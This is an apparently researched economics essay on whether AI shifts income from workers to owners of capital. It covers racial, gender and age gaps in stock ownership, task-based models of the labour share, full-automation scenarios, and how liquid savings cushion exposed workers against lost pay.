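Stock ownership differs even more between rich and poor than between racial groups. The richest tenth of households owned about 87% of household stock wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reports that the richest 1% own more than half. Duprey's *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (2026) calculates that they own 88 times as much as the bottom half of the population. The bottom half therefore owns around 0.6%.

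Figures like these may slightly exaggerate the concentration. The quarterly accounts they appear to come from list workplace retirement plans separately from shares, and many middle-income workers own shares through those plans. Axios also overstates the point when it says that 90% of the population "hasn't benefited from the booming market". By its own figures, the other 90% of households own about 13% of $67.8 trillion, an average of roughly $73,000 each, though many own none of it.

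Household wealth as a whole is less concentrated than stocks, but the top 1% held 32.5% of it, the largest share since the quarterly accounts began in 1989, while the bottom half held 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). Since 2019, the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

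Bureaucracy Times reports that the median net worth of the poorest quarter of families fell from $3,800 to $1,700 between 2022 and 2025. The median for families without a high school diploma fell 55%, to $18,600.

According to Megaw (2026), in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*, the value of the shares that households own, directly and through funds, rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Spread evenly, that would be about $80,000 for each of the country's roughly 134 million households. If the gains followed 2022 ownership patterns, the average White family gained about $105,000, the average Black family $8,800 and the average Hispanic family $7,700.

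Demos' *Stock market highs reveal racial economic divides not broad prosperity* argues that market highs mainly reflect the finances of "mostly white and wealthy families at the very top". Wealth matters here as well as race, because most White families do not own much stock either. In 2022, a third of White families owned no shares, and half of those that owned any had less than $67,800 worth. The averages for White families are high because a few of them hold very large amounts.

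### Women and men

Gender gaps in ownership are much harder to measure than racial gaps, because the Survey of Consumer Finances records only one balance sheet per couple. If a husband has $100,000 in his retirement plan and his wife has $10,000 in hers, the survey shows only a family with $110,000.

Another problem with the survey is that the Federal Reserve assigns an opposite-sex couple the race of the man, so it counts a Latina married to a White man as part of a White family.

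The Philadelphia Fed's *Why Some Americans Don't Invest in the Stock Market* reports that 42.8% of adults surveyed in January 2025 said they personally owned shares. Surveys that ask whether anyone in the family owns shares put the figure closer to 60%. The researchers think the wording of the question is the likely reason for the difference. If so, many adults own no shares themselves but live with someone who does. The paper also cites earlier research that found gaps in share ownership by gender, race and education.

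Comparing single women with single men also separates women's wealth from men's, because each balance sheet belongs to one person. But many single women are widows who inherited a couple's savings, and many others are raising children on one income, so the typical single woman's wealth is a poor guide to what a married secretary owns in her own name.

Earnings over a whole career give an indirect measure, since most people buy shares out of their pay. Urban Institute estimates how much people aged 61 to 65 in 2025 had earned over their working lives. The last column shows what each would have put into a retirement plan by saving 6% of every pay cheque, before any investment growth:

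| Average person aged 61 to 65 | Lifetime earnings | 6% of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| White man | $3.4 million | $204,000 |
| Black or Hispanic man | $2.1 million | $126,000 |
| White woman | $2.0 million | $120,000 |
| Black woman | $1.5 million | $90,000 |
| Hispanic woman | $985,500 | $59,000 |

The table suggests that a Hispanic woman would have less than a third of a White man's savings even if both saved at the same rate for their whole careers. Actual balances must differ more, because low-paid people often save a smaller share of their pay or have no savings plan.

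White women hold about half of the jobs that Goldman and colleagues identified as most vulnerable, and White families have a median net worth of $332,100. But a secretary's family may not have that much wealth, and if it does, the shares may be in her husband's name. Secretaries rank very low on Manning and Aguirre's measure of adaptive capacity.

### Old and young

Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026), which credits steady stock market gains. This is the result of a long trend. Between 1983 and 2022, the relative wealth of people over 75 rose sharply while that of every other age group fell, according to a paper by New York University economist Edward Wolff quoted in Exploring the Problem Space's *Wealth and Age Part III*.

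The median for families headed by someone under 35, by contrast, fell 23% between 2022 and 2025, to $33,000. The Federal Reserve attributes the fall to the reversal of earlier gains in business equity. This age group includes the 22-to-25-year-olds who have missed out on first jobs in exposed occupations. They have had little time to buy shares, and starting a career late would give them still less.

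Some of them will inherit shares, but the chances are unequal. The Urban Institute followed the generation born between 1943 and 1951. In 1983, when they were roughly in their thirties, the average White family had $198,900 more wealth than the average Black family. By 2025 the gap was over $1.7 million. People of colour also receive fewer inheritances, so much of older White families' stock market gains will probably pass to younger White families.

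### Shareholders in other countries

In 2022, 58% of American households owned shares, a much higher rate than in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023). A rise in share prices would directly reach a smaller proportion of families in those countries. Still, many Americans own only a few shares while a small number own most of them, and the Urban Institute reports that very few rich countries divide their wealth as unequally as the United States does.

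### Who owns the AI companies

Investors can own listed AI companies through any broad fund. By late 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta, Apple and Tesla made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. In 2022, the median Black family with a retirement account held $39,000 in it. If all of that were in a fund that tracks the index, about $13,000 would be in those seven companies. The median White family with an account would have about $33,000 in them. Many accounts also hold bonds and foreign shares, so the real amounts are lower, but the ratio between the groups would be similar.

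Founders own far larger stakes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, owned about 3.5% of the company in 2025. If Black families own the same share of Nvidia as they do of other stocks, together they hold less than half as much of it as Huang does.

Companies that have not yet sold shares to the public have far fewer owners. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about 26% of the business and Microsoft held about 27%. The other 47% belonged to current and former staff and to investors, including SoftBank. No individual owns the foundation's stake, and its gains are meant to pay for charitable work. Microsoft's shareholders also indirectly owned a small part of OpenAI.

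Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion a year later. Ordinary families could not buy its shares directly during that rise, because American rules largely restrict the sale of private companies' shares to "accredited" investors. An individual usually qualifies by earning more than $200,000 a year or by having a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. The median family of every racial group falls short of the wealth test. Index funds can buy shares in such a company once it goes public, but by then the price already includes the early growth.

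Employees of AI companies are the exception among people who live on wages, because their employers pay them partly in shares. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former employees sold $6.6 billion worth of their shares to investors. Workers need a job at one of these companies to be paid this way, and White workers are more likely than Black and Latino workers to be employed in the fields where McKinsey expects AI-related capital to concentrate. A receptionist at an AI company may well receive some shares, but Lee and Morgan would not, because their clinic only bought the software.

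## Does AI shift income from wages to owners of capital?

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to owners of capital as profit, rent and interest. If AI lowers the labour share, people with few assets will fall behind people with many, though their pay could still rise if the economy grows enough.

### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model behind most of this research. It treats production as a long list of tasks, each of which either people or machines do. In the simplest version, businesses spend the same amount on every task. If machines do a fraction I of the tasks, their owners receive a fraction I of the income and workers receive the rest:

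labour share = 1 − I

average wage = (1 − I) × output per worker

Suppose machines do 40% of tasks, output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 60%, so the average wage is $60,000. AI then raises the share of tasks done by machines, I, from 0.40 to 0.45, and the labour share falls to 55%. The wage stays at $60,000 only if output per worker rises 9.1%, to $109,091 ($60,000 ÷ 0.55).

| Rise in output per worker | Average wage | Owners' income per worker |
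|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| 5% | $57,750 | $47,250 |
| 9.1% | $60,000 | $49,091 |
| 15% | $63,250 | $51,750 |

Owners of capital gain in every case, but whether workers gain depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the people they replace. Software that answers billing questions for slightly less than a clerk's salary takes away the clerk's work and adds almost nothing to output, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. If the software costs a hundredth of the salary, it frees a lot of money for other uses, and some of that money pays for other people's work.

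Wages also depend on how closely AI can substitute for workers. In the main scenario of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), automation raises output per worker and wages while shifting income towards capital. If AI is instead a perfect substitute for workers, wages fall.

The weakest part of the simple model is its assumption that spending is equal on every task. If billing questions become a hundred times cheaper to answer and patients don't ask many more, clinics will spend far less on this task, and the software's owners will receive a much smaller share of the income than the formula gives them.

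### New tasks for people

Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In the model, these raise the labour share again, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. If AI takes over five tasks in every hundred but people gain three new ones, the labour share falls to 58% instead of 55%, and output per worker has to rise only 3.4% to keep wages level.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about 60% of American workers in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But nobody has a reliable measure of how fast new work appears. In Autor's data, titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of labour in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000, which suggests that new work sped up. An earlier study by Lin, which used a different catalogue of jobs, puts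 new work at 8.2% in 1990 and 4.4% in 2000, which suggests that it slowed down.

Lin also found that new work concentrates in dense places with many skilled workers. A typist in rural Alabama may therefore get little from new tasks, even if they restore the national labour share.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) shows how much difference new tasks could make. In the simulation, the labour share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear, or about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation. These figures are not forecasts. They follow from the simulation's assumptions, including that new tasks are as productive as old ones. The outcome also depends on whether people or AI do the new tasks, since AI that can learn an old task may be able to learn a new one.

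### Can wages rise while the labour share falls?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a fall in labour's share of income normally raises the average wage. They fitted a standard production model to data from the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, and estimate that this holds in all 12. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) goes with a 2.4% higher average wage, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

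The estimate assumes that companies compete. Autor and Kausik say that if labor's share of income falls because companies use market power to raise prices or hold down pay, wages should fall too.

The result also depends on the units used to measure capital. In the simplest version of their formula, the effect of the labour share on the wage is 1 − λ × ln k, where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. Their American result implies that k is roughly $200. With λ at 0.6, the effect is about −2.2, so a falling share raises wages. If k is measured in thousands of dollars, it becomes 0.2, the effect becomes about +2, and a falling share lowers wages. Using dollars and hours amounts to assuming that a dollar's worth of machinery replaces an hour of work in a newly automated task. In theory, the share and the wage can still move in opposite directions, but the 16% figure deserves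 little weight.

Autor and Kausik expect a falling labour share to increase inequality even if average wages rise, because capital ownership is so uneven.

### Higher returns on wealth

The task model describes how income is split between workers and owners, but not how much owners earn on each dollar they hold. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue in *Uneven Growth* that automation raises that return too.

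In many older models, savers will supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, say 5%. Automation raises the demand for machines, so the return rises at first. People then save more and businesses build more machines until the return falls back to 5%. In the long run workers get the gains, because labor is the only scarce input. If savers instead need a higher return to hold more capital, the return stays higher, say at 6%. Owners then keep part of the gains, and wages at the bottom can stagnate even as the economy becomes more productive.

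A one-point rise in returns matters a lot to families who already have money. An investment of $1 million, with returns reinvested for 20 years, grows to $2.65 million at 5% and $3.21 million at 6%, while a family that starts with nothing gains nothing from the higher return. At average 2022 shareholdings, one extra point is worth $3,750 a year to a White family and $314 to a Black family.

Returns on safe assets and on productive assets such as businesses have followed different trends, so Moll and colleagues extended their model to cover several kinds of asset. They find that automation explains part of the growth in income and wealth inequality, and that the returns that matter for their argument have risen. A family with its savings in a bank account would probably miss most of that rise. The evidence comes from automation that predates chatbots and mostly affected different workers.

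### Narrower pay gaps and wider wealth gaps

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studies that difference in who is affected by combining a task model with data on individual households. Earlier automation raised inequality in both wages and wealth. But the paper finds that AI could lower wage inequality, because it can do the work of some highly paid people.

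AI could narrow the pay gap between two workers while widening the wealth gap between them. For example, an actuary might earn $200,000 and own $600,000 of shares, while a receptionist earns $38,000 and owns none. If AI lowers the actuary's pay by 10% and leaves the receptionist's unchanged, the actuary's pay falls from 5.3 times the receptionist's to 4.7 times. If AI also raises share prices by 10%, the actuary's shares gain $60,000 in value.

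Rockall and colleagues also let companies choose how much AI to use, which makes the effect on wealth especially strong. Suppose software that does half of a job costs $15,000 a year. Using it for half of the receptionist's work saves $19,000 in pay, or $4,000 after the cost of the software. Using it for half of the actuary's work saves $85,000. Companies therefore have much more reason to automate expensive work, and the savings add to the income of whoever owns the companies. They warn that models without this choice understate the trade-off between inequality and efficiency.

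The narrower pay gap is the less certain result. AI also tends to make people more productive at the tasks high earners do, so their pay may rise instead. The wage evidence so far is weak, but it points away from a narrower gap, since the largest relative wage falls in Edlich and Slok's data were in the lowest-paid exposed occupations. If the IMF model's main result came true, the pay gap between Black and White workers might shrink while the wealth gap grew, because White workers hold more of the well-paid exposed jobs and White families own more shares.

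### What if machines could do everything?

In all these models, some work remains for people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set off a wide debate by asking what would happen if no work remained. They revisit the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, and they think he was wrong about the past. In their view, a worker can use only so many tools, so as owners accumulated capital, each extra machine earned less and each worker became more valuable, which corrected inequality from this source.

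If robots and AI could do all human work, new machines would no longer need people to run them. Returns on capital would then stay high as capital accumulated, instead of falling. The owners' share of income would approach 100%, and income would become as unequal as ownership of capital.

They illustrate this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all Americans held their wealth in the same index fund, full automation would raise the American income Gini to about 0.75.

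Trammell and Patel expect a worse outcome than that. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house adds nothing to the production of robots or software. The Gini coefficient for ownership of public company shares is over 0.9. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't invest in, have grown from 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19% now. Rich families also save more of their income and tend to earn higher returns, so the wealth gap would keep growing. Trammell and Patel propose a steep worldwide tax on capital. They don't predict when full automation will arrive.

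Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that the owners' share could rise a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. That would require machines that are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital that forever grows faster than the workforce. Capital keeps growing only while the next machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. Fast progress makes this harder, because new AI hardware makes last year's obsolete. If hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the next machine has to earn 33% of its price each year, however many machines already exist. Once returns drop below that, capital stops growing, perhaps with owners receiving 70% of income.

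A fall in the labour share could hurt people without capital. If it fell from 60% to 30%, output per worker would have to double to keep the average wage steady.

Albrecht's second objection is that the tax could lower wages. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax on capital income means investments have to earn 5% before tax. Businesses drop the projects that would have earned less, so workers have less equipment and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still save less.

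This dispute and Moll and colleagues' argument both depend on how much saving responds to returns. If savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, automation can't raise the return for long, and workers bear the capital tax. If savers need higher returns to supply more, automation enriches owners, and owners bear part of the tax. Albrecht uses the fixed return as a benchmark and accepts that it may not hold.

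In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions the essay's unstated assumption that today's property rights would survive a change this large. If they did not, calculations about who inherits which shares would mean little.

### Would people still pay for human work?

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks people might pay more for work done by humans. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Imas described experiments in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they heard there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped sharply, while the price of the AI-made one did not change. Imas suggests that patients may likewise pay more for a doctor who delivers the diagnosis in person, even if software does everything else.

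Trammell took up this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), with a simple model of what people enjoy:

enjoyment = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the amount of machine-made goods each person consumes and L the amount of human work, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much enjoyment as human work, so the model seems to favour machines. But people tire of anything they have plenty of. Suppose L stays at 1 while machines multiply. Spending on each kind of good equals its quantity times the enjoyment the last unit adds, which gives these results:

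| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Machine-made goods become so plentiful that they cost almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their money on each other.

Trammell nonetheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run. Beaches and patented products would stay scarce too, and armies and lawyers would keep buying machines to outdo their rivals. Inventors would add new machine-made goods before people tired of the old ones. Human services also take up the customer's time, and many people wouldn't sit through a mediocre concert even if it were free. Today, total pay in American arts, entertainment and recreation is less than 0.6% of national output.

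Even then, Trammell thinks wages might rise, since people could still trade their work for what the robots make. With a labour share near zero, workers would have little influence and little of the total income, but they need not be poorer than they are now.

### When customers get the gains, and shares fall

Trammell and Patel use a desert with a few oases to illustrate how capital owners can lose income. The oasis owners can charge a lot for water. If they all dig more wells, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total, while everyone who drinks it benefits.

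In industries where companies compete, much of the savings from AI could go to customers rather than owners of capital. If only one insurer uses AI to cut the cost of a policy from $500 to $450, it keeps the $50. But if all insurers buy the same software, each can win customers by cutting its price, and most of the $50 ends up with policyholders. People who own no shares would benefit as customers, though $50 off a policy is little help to a claims clerk who has lost a job. Much also depends on competition among software suppliers, since a single supplier could raise its fee until it had most of the savings.

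Computing has behaved like the oases so far. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said the value of computation was halving every 18 months, and Patel cited research by the economist Chad Jones showing that computing's share of the economy has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown enormously. AI may be changing this. Patel noted that renting Nvidia's H100 chip costs more now than it did three years ago, although better chips are available.

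Shareholders could lose even if profits rise. A share is worth roughly its yearly dividend divided by the return investors require. A $5 dividend at a required return of 5% gives a price of $100. If AI doubles the dividend to $10 but fast growth pushes the required return to 12%, the price falls to about $83. Citing work by Chow and colleagues, Trammell and Patel concede that share prices may fall, but they still expect dividends to rise.

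Share prices are also high. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, notes that they are near a record relative to earnings, which are themselves a record share of the economy. A worker who buys shares now is paying for profits that investors already expect, and will gain more than usual only if AI does better than investors think. A stock market crash would narrow the dollar wealth gap between racial groups, but it wouldn't give a laid-off receptionist any money.

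### Where the labour share and profits stand in 2026

American workers now receive the smallest share of income on record. The usual measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), covers businesses outside farming and goes back to 1947. The Commerce Department's measure divides employees' pay and benefits by the whole country's income.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share, nonfarm business (BLS) | 66.2% in late 1960; 63.9% in early 2000 | 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 |
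| Pay and benefits, share of national income (Commerce Department) | At least 50% in every year since 1929 | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Corporate profits after tax, share of output | 5.8% in 2000; 10.7% in late 2024 | 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026 |

The 1960 figure comes from Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), and the 2000 figure from Popular Information. The latest BLS share comes from EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Commerce Department's share from Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and the profit figures from Baker. The BLS share was 53.8% a year before the third quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and fell 1.6% over that year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), so it is probably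 still around 53%.

Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* disputes both that the labour share has been in long decline and that AI is speeding this up. Imas told Patel that one study finds no decline when it keeps the accounting rules constant. These rules can change the share substantially. Suppose a company sells $100 of goods, pays $60 in wages and spends $10 on software. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, the company has produced $90 and the labour share is 67%. If they treat it as an investment, the company has produced $100 and the labour share is 60%. Changes in these rules can distort comparisons across decades, but they are a poor explanation for a drop of a full percentage point between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

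Most of the decline came too early for generative AI to have caused it. According to Phillips, the BLS share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least seven points of the 11-point fall since 2000 came long before ChatGPT. Autor and Kausik list older technology, globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies among the leading explanations. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's recent productivity gains also predate AI.

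Industry profits give mixed evidence on whether AI is shifting income to owners of capital. Baker reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 303% for makers of computers and electronics and 270% in the information industry, while the economy grew 53.5% before adjusting for inflation. AI has probably added to profits in both industries. But profits also rose 292% in chemicals, which are largely drugs, and 590% in fossil fuels. Higher oil prices raise oil companies' income and lower the labour share without any automation.

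AI could also be raising profits before it replaces many workers. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that cost their maker $4 billion. The maker records a $6 billion profit at once, but the buyer spreads its $10 billion cost over the chips' life, at $2 billion a year if they last five years. In the first year, the two companies' combined profits rise by $4 billion even if the chips bring in no revenue. If customers never pay enough for the AI services, the buyer's later losses will cancel that gain.

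The wage data suggest that AI has moved little income from workers to owners so far. Baker calculates that the rise in the profit share since late 2024 is worth $460 billion a year. Edlich and Slok estimate that exposed occupations have lost $28 billion a year in pay, which is probably an overestimate. Even if AI caused all of that loss and every dollar became profit, it would explain only about 6% of the increase. Their figure leaves out young people whom companies never hired, so the true loss could be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to account for most of the rise.

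## Do the losses compound for people with exposed jobs and little capital?

Arguments that AI will hurt people with exposed jobs and little capital usually combine two claims. The first is *overlap*, meaning that the people who lose wages also own too little to share in the profits. The second is *compounding*, meaning that each loss makes the other larger. The losses overlap for Morgan, the receptionist who owns no shares, if the clinic replaces Morgan with software and Morgan gains nothing when share prices rise. They compound if Morgan, having no savings, then pays the rent with a credit card and spends the next three years paying it off.

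Researchers test for overlap by counting the people who have both an exposed job and little capital, and for compounding by comparing how the same loss of income affects families with and without savings. The evidence so far suggests, roughly, that overlap is fairly uncommon but compounding is severe for the people it affects.

### Adding wages and capital income

A Federal Reserve governor, Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, separates household income into pay from work and earnings from capital. For a group with no other income, the effect of AI on its total income is:

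change in income = wage share × change in wages + capital share × change in capital income

The wage share here is the share of a group's own income that comes from work, unlike the national labour share. Suppose wages fall 10% and capital income rises 20%. A group that gets 95% of its income from wages loses 8.5% (0.95 × −10% + 0.05 × 20%). A group that gets 70% from wages loses 1%. Only groups that get more than a third of their income from capital gain overall.

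AI could also raise wages. Barr describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses. With AI they took 40% less time, and the people who had done worst without it improved the most. If employers paid more for the improved work, wages might rise for some people with little capital. Barr thinks it is unclear whether AI will narrow or widen inequality.

The same sum works in dollars. Three families each earn $60,000. The first owns $67,800 of shares, the median among White families who owned any in 2022. The second owns $16,500, the median among Black families who owned any. The third owns none, like most Black and Hispanic families. Wages then fall 10% and share prices rise 10%:

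| Shares owned | Lost wages, year one | Gain on shares | Net result, year one | Net result after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $67,800 | −$6,000 | +$6,780 | +$780 | −$23,220 |
| $16,500 | −$6,000 | +$1,650 | −$4,350 | −$28,350 |
| None | −$6,000 | $0 | −$6,000 | −$30,000 |

The last column assumes that wages stay at the lower level and share prices stay at the higher one. The first family is ahead for a year and then loses $6,000 every year, because the wage loss recurs and the price gain came only once. Higher dividends would help very little, since a lasting 10% rise would add $136 a year if the shares paid 2%.

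If share prices instead rose 10% in each of the five years, the first family would end up about $11,400 ahead and the second would still be nearly $20,000 behind. Owning some shares is therefore poor insurance against a lasting pay cut. A family would need $300,000 of shares for a single 10% rise to cover five years of this pay cut.

So far the example shows only overlap. Every family lost the same $6,000 a year in wages, and the families with little capital had less to offset the loss.

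### When a family has to sell

The losses compound when a family has to use its savings. Suppose the first two families each lose $20,000 of income in a year and sell shares to cover it, paying no tax on the sale. The first family sells 29% of its shares and has $47,800 of shares left, while the second sells all of its shares and is still $3,500 short.

Before the loss, the first family had about four times as much in shares as the second. Afterwards the second has nothing, so the ratio has become infinite, but the dollar gap has narrowed from $51,300 to $47,800. Someone could cite the ratio to show that AI had widened the wealth gap, or the dollar figures to show that it had narrowed it.

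Compounding is easier to see in what the same loss eventually costs each family. Suppose shares return 7% a year and the second family puts the missing $3,500 on a credit card at 20%. After five years, the first family is about $28,000 poorer, which is what its $20,000 would have grown to. The second family has missed out on about $23,100 of shares and owes $8,700, a total of roughly $31,800. It loses about $3,800 more because it started with less and had to borrow.

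A family with no shares would owe nearly $50,000 if it borrowed the whole amount on those terms. Few lenders would allow that, so the family would more likely have to cut its spending or fall behind on its bills.

### Most exposed workers have some protection

The best test of whether exposed jobs and little capital overlap uses the adaptive capacity index, which combines liquid wealth, transferable skills, local job density and age. Manning and Aguirre compared this index with exposure across 356 occupations. The most exposed quarter of workers, those in occupations with a β of at least 46%, numbered 37.1 million. Of these, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, 6.1 million were in occupations in the lowest quarter, and 4.5 million were in between.

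If exposure were unrelated to adaptive capacity, about 9.3 million of the 37.1 million would be in the lowest quarter for capacity. The actual number is a third smaller. Exposure has a correlation of 0.50 with adaptive capacity and 0.59 with liquid wealth alone. On the whole, workers in the occupations most exposed to AI software have more savings than other workers, which counts against a general overlap between exposed jobs and little capital.

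The other parts of the index matter less. Exposed workers tend to live in places with more jobs (0.43), and their skills transfer slightly better (0.23). They are also a little more likely to be over 55 (0.15), which lowers their capacity.

The average covers two kinds of office work that differ in exposure and capacity. Professional and managerial occupations employ 56.9 million people, with an average exposure of 0.40 and an average capacity rank of 0.73. Administrative support occupations employ 17.8 million, with a higher average exposure (0.53) and a lower average capacity rank (0.36).

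All of the 6.1 million work in ten occupations. Three of these occupations account for about 5 million workers: general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and medical secretaries (831,000). About 86% of the 6.1 million, or roughly 5.2 million, are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

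The 6.1 million people do not include receptionists such as Lee and Morgan, who rank at 0.30 on adaptive capacity, just above the cut-off of 0.25. Raising the cut-off to include everyone ranked at 0.30 would add about 1.3 million people, among them translators, insurance claims clerks and tax preparers. The choice of cut-off therefore affects the size of the count quite heavily, but not the kind of job it includes.

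The count also misses people in well-off occupations who have almost no savings. If a fifth of the 26.5 million workers in high-capacity occupations had almost nothing saved, that would be 5.3 million people, nearly as many as the group Manning and Aguirre call vulnerable. Nobody has published the actual number, because the index has only one wealth figure for each occupation.

Kneebone and Holmes also found about 6 million, but they counted exposed workers in lower-income households, so the two groups differ. The other count includes a secretary married to a surgeon, while theirs could include a low-paid bookkeeper in a high-capacity occupation. Still, by both methods, between a sixth and a fifth of highly exposed workers are also badly placed to cope.

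### Where the vulnerable workers live

Manning and Aguirre also estimated the share of vulnerable workers in 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The average is 3.9%, and nine out of ten areas are between 3.1% and 5.2%. San Jose (2.9%), Seattle (3.1%) and San Francisco (3.4%) are below average, although these big technology centres are highly exposed to AI software.

The share of vulnerable workers is highest, at up to 6.9%, in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma; state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, and Carson City, Nevada; and small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities and state governments employ many clerks. Big cities have the largest number of vulnerable workers because they have the most people.

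When employers automate jobs, the savings don't all go to shareholders. A secretary replaced by software loses as much at a state university as at a company, but the university has no shareholders to collect the savings. Some of the money goes to the owners of the software company, and the rest stays in the university's budget, where it might pay for a lecturer or hold down fees.

### Objections to the index

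The economist Dimitris Papanikolaou reviewed an earlier draft of the study in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025). His main objection is that exposure is different from displacement, and that it matters how exposure is spread across a job. If software handles only an economist's expense reports, the economist has more time for economics and may become more valuable. But when automatic switching took over a telephone operator's whole job, demand for operators collapsed. A β of 0.5 can describe a job in which AI does half the tasks completely or one in which it speeds up every task.

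Workers can also lose pay in an occupation that is growing. Papanikolaou draws on work with Kogan and others that followed individual earnings between 1980 and 2010. Some technologies raised demand for an occupation, yet people already in it lost a little pay while newcomers earned more. The losses were largest for older workers and for those who were highly paid for their occupation, probably because their skills were hard to use elsewhere.

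If AI works the same way, some of the 26.5 million could do badly even though their occupations look resilient. So far its effects have differed by age. The payroll data show young people missing out on jobs while experienced workers keep theirs.

Papanikolaou also questions the index's exclusion of home values, since homes are the main form of saving for many households. Counting them could change the ranking of occupations, and it would probably matter for Black families, whose wealth has grown mostly through home equity. Manning and Aguirre leave homes out because they are hard to turn into cash, but a paid-off home still lowers its owner's monthly costs after a layoff.

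The index's equal weights are another weakness. Papanikolaou would prefer weights based on evidence of how much each factor protects people who lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre tried several other versions of the index, and clerical workers remained the vulnerable group in all of them.

A more serious problem is that the evidence behind the index comes mostly from layoffs at single employers or in single places. Manning and colleagues warn that the index may be a poor guide if AI affects a cluster of related occupations at once. The index credits a secretary with skills that would suit a payroll clerk, and reduces that credit only slightly if the BLS expects payroll jobs to decline. Those skills would be worth much less if AI took both jobs at once. The same is true of web developers who could become software testers. The index probably overstates how well both groups would cope with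 a fast, broad change.

### What savings do for spending

Bank records provide the strongest evidence that low wealth makes an income loss worse. Ganong, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Wealth, Race, and Consumption Smoothing of Typical Labor Income Shocks*, followed nearly two million households with JPMorgan Chase accounts. They matched the accounts to voter records in Florida, Georgia and Louisiana, where people state their race when they register.

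Comparing each household's pay with its spending would be misleading, because people often change both at once. Someone who takes unpaid leave for a holiday earns less and spends more. So Ganong and colleagues used changes in the pay of each person's co-workers, such as a drop in hours across a whole shop, to isolate changes in pay that the person did not choose. They then measured how spending on everyday goods and services responded:

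| Households | Cut in spending when income falls 10% |
|---|---|
| All | 2.1% |
| White | 1.6% |
| Hispanic | 2.9% |
| Black | 3.4% |
| Tenth with the most liquid savings | 0.8% |
| Tenth with the least liquid savings | 5.0% |

Savings matter more than race in these results. When Ganong and colleagues compared households with similar liquid wealth, about 80% of the differences between Black, Hispanic and White households disappeared, and the rest could have been due to chance.

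That result rests partly on an estimate, because the bank could see only some of each household's savings, and White households hold more of theirs outside their current accounts. Controlling for current account balances alone removed between a quarter and a half of the racial gap. The 80% comes from using the Survey of Consumer Finances to estimate the rest of the savings.

Some of the households with little saved may also care less about keeping their spending steady, in which case giving them money would change their behaviour less than the table suggests. Ganong and colleagues accept that their data can't rule this out.

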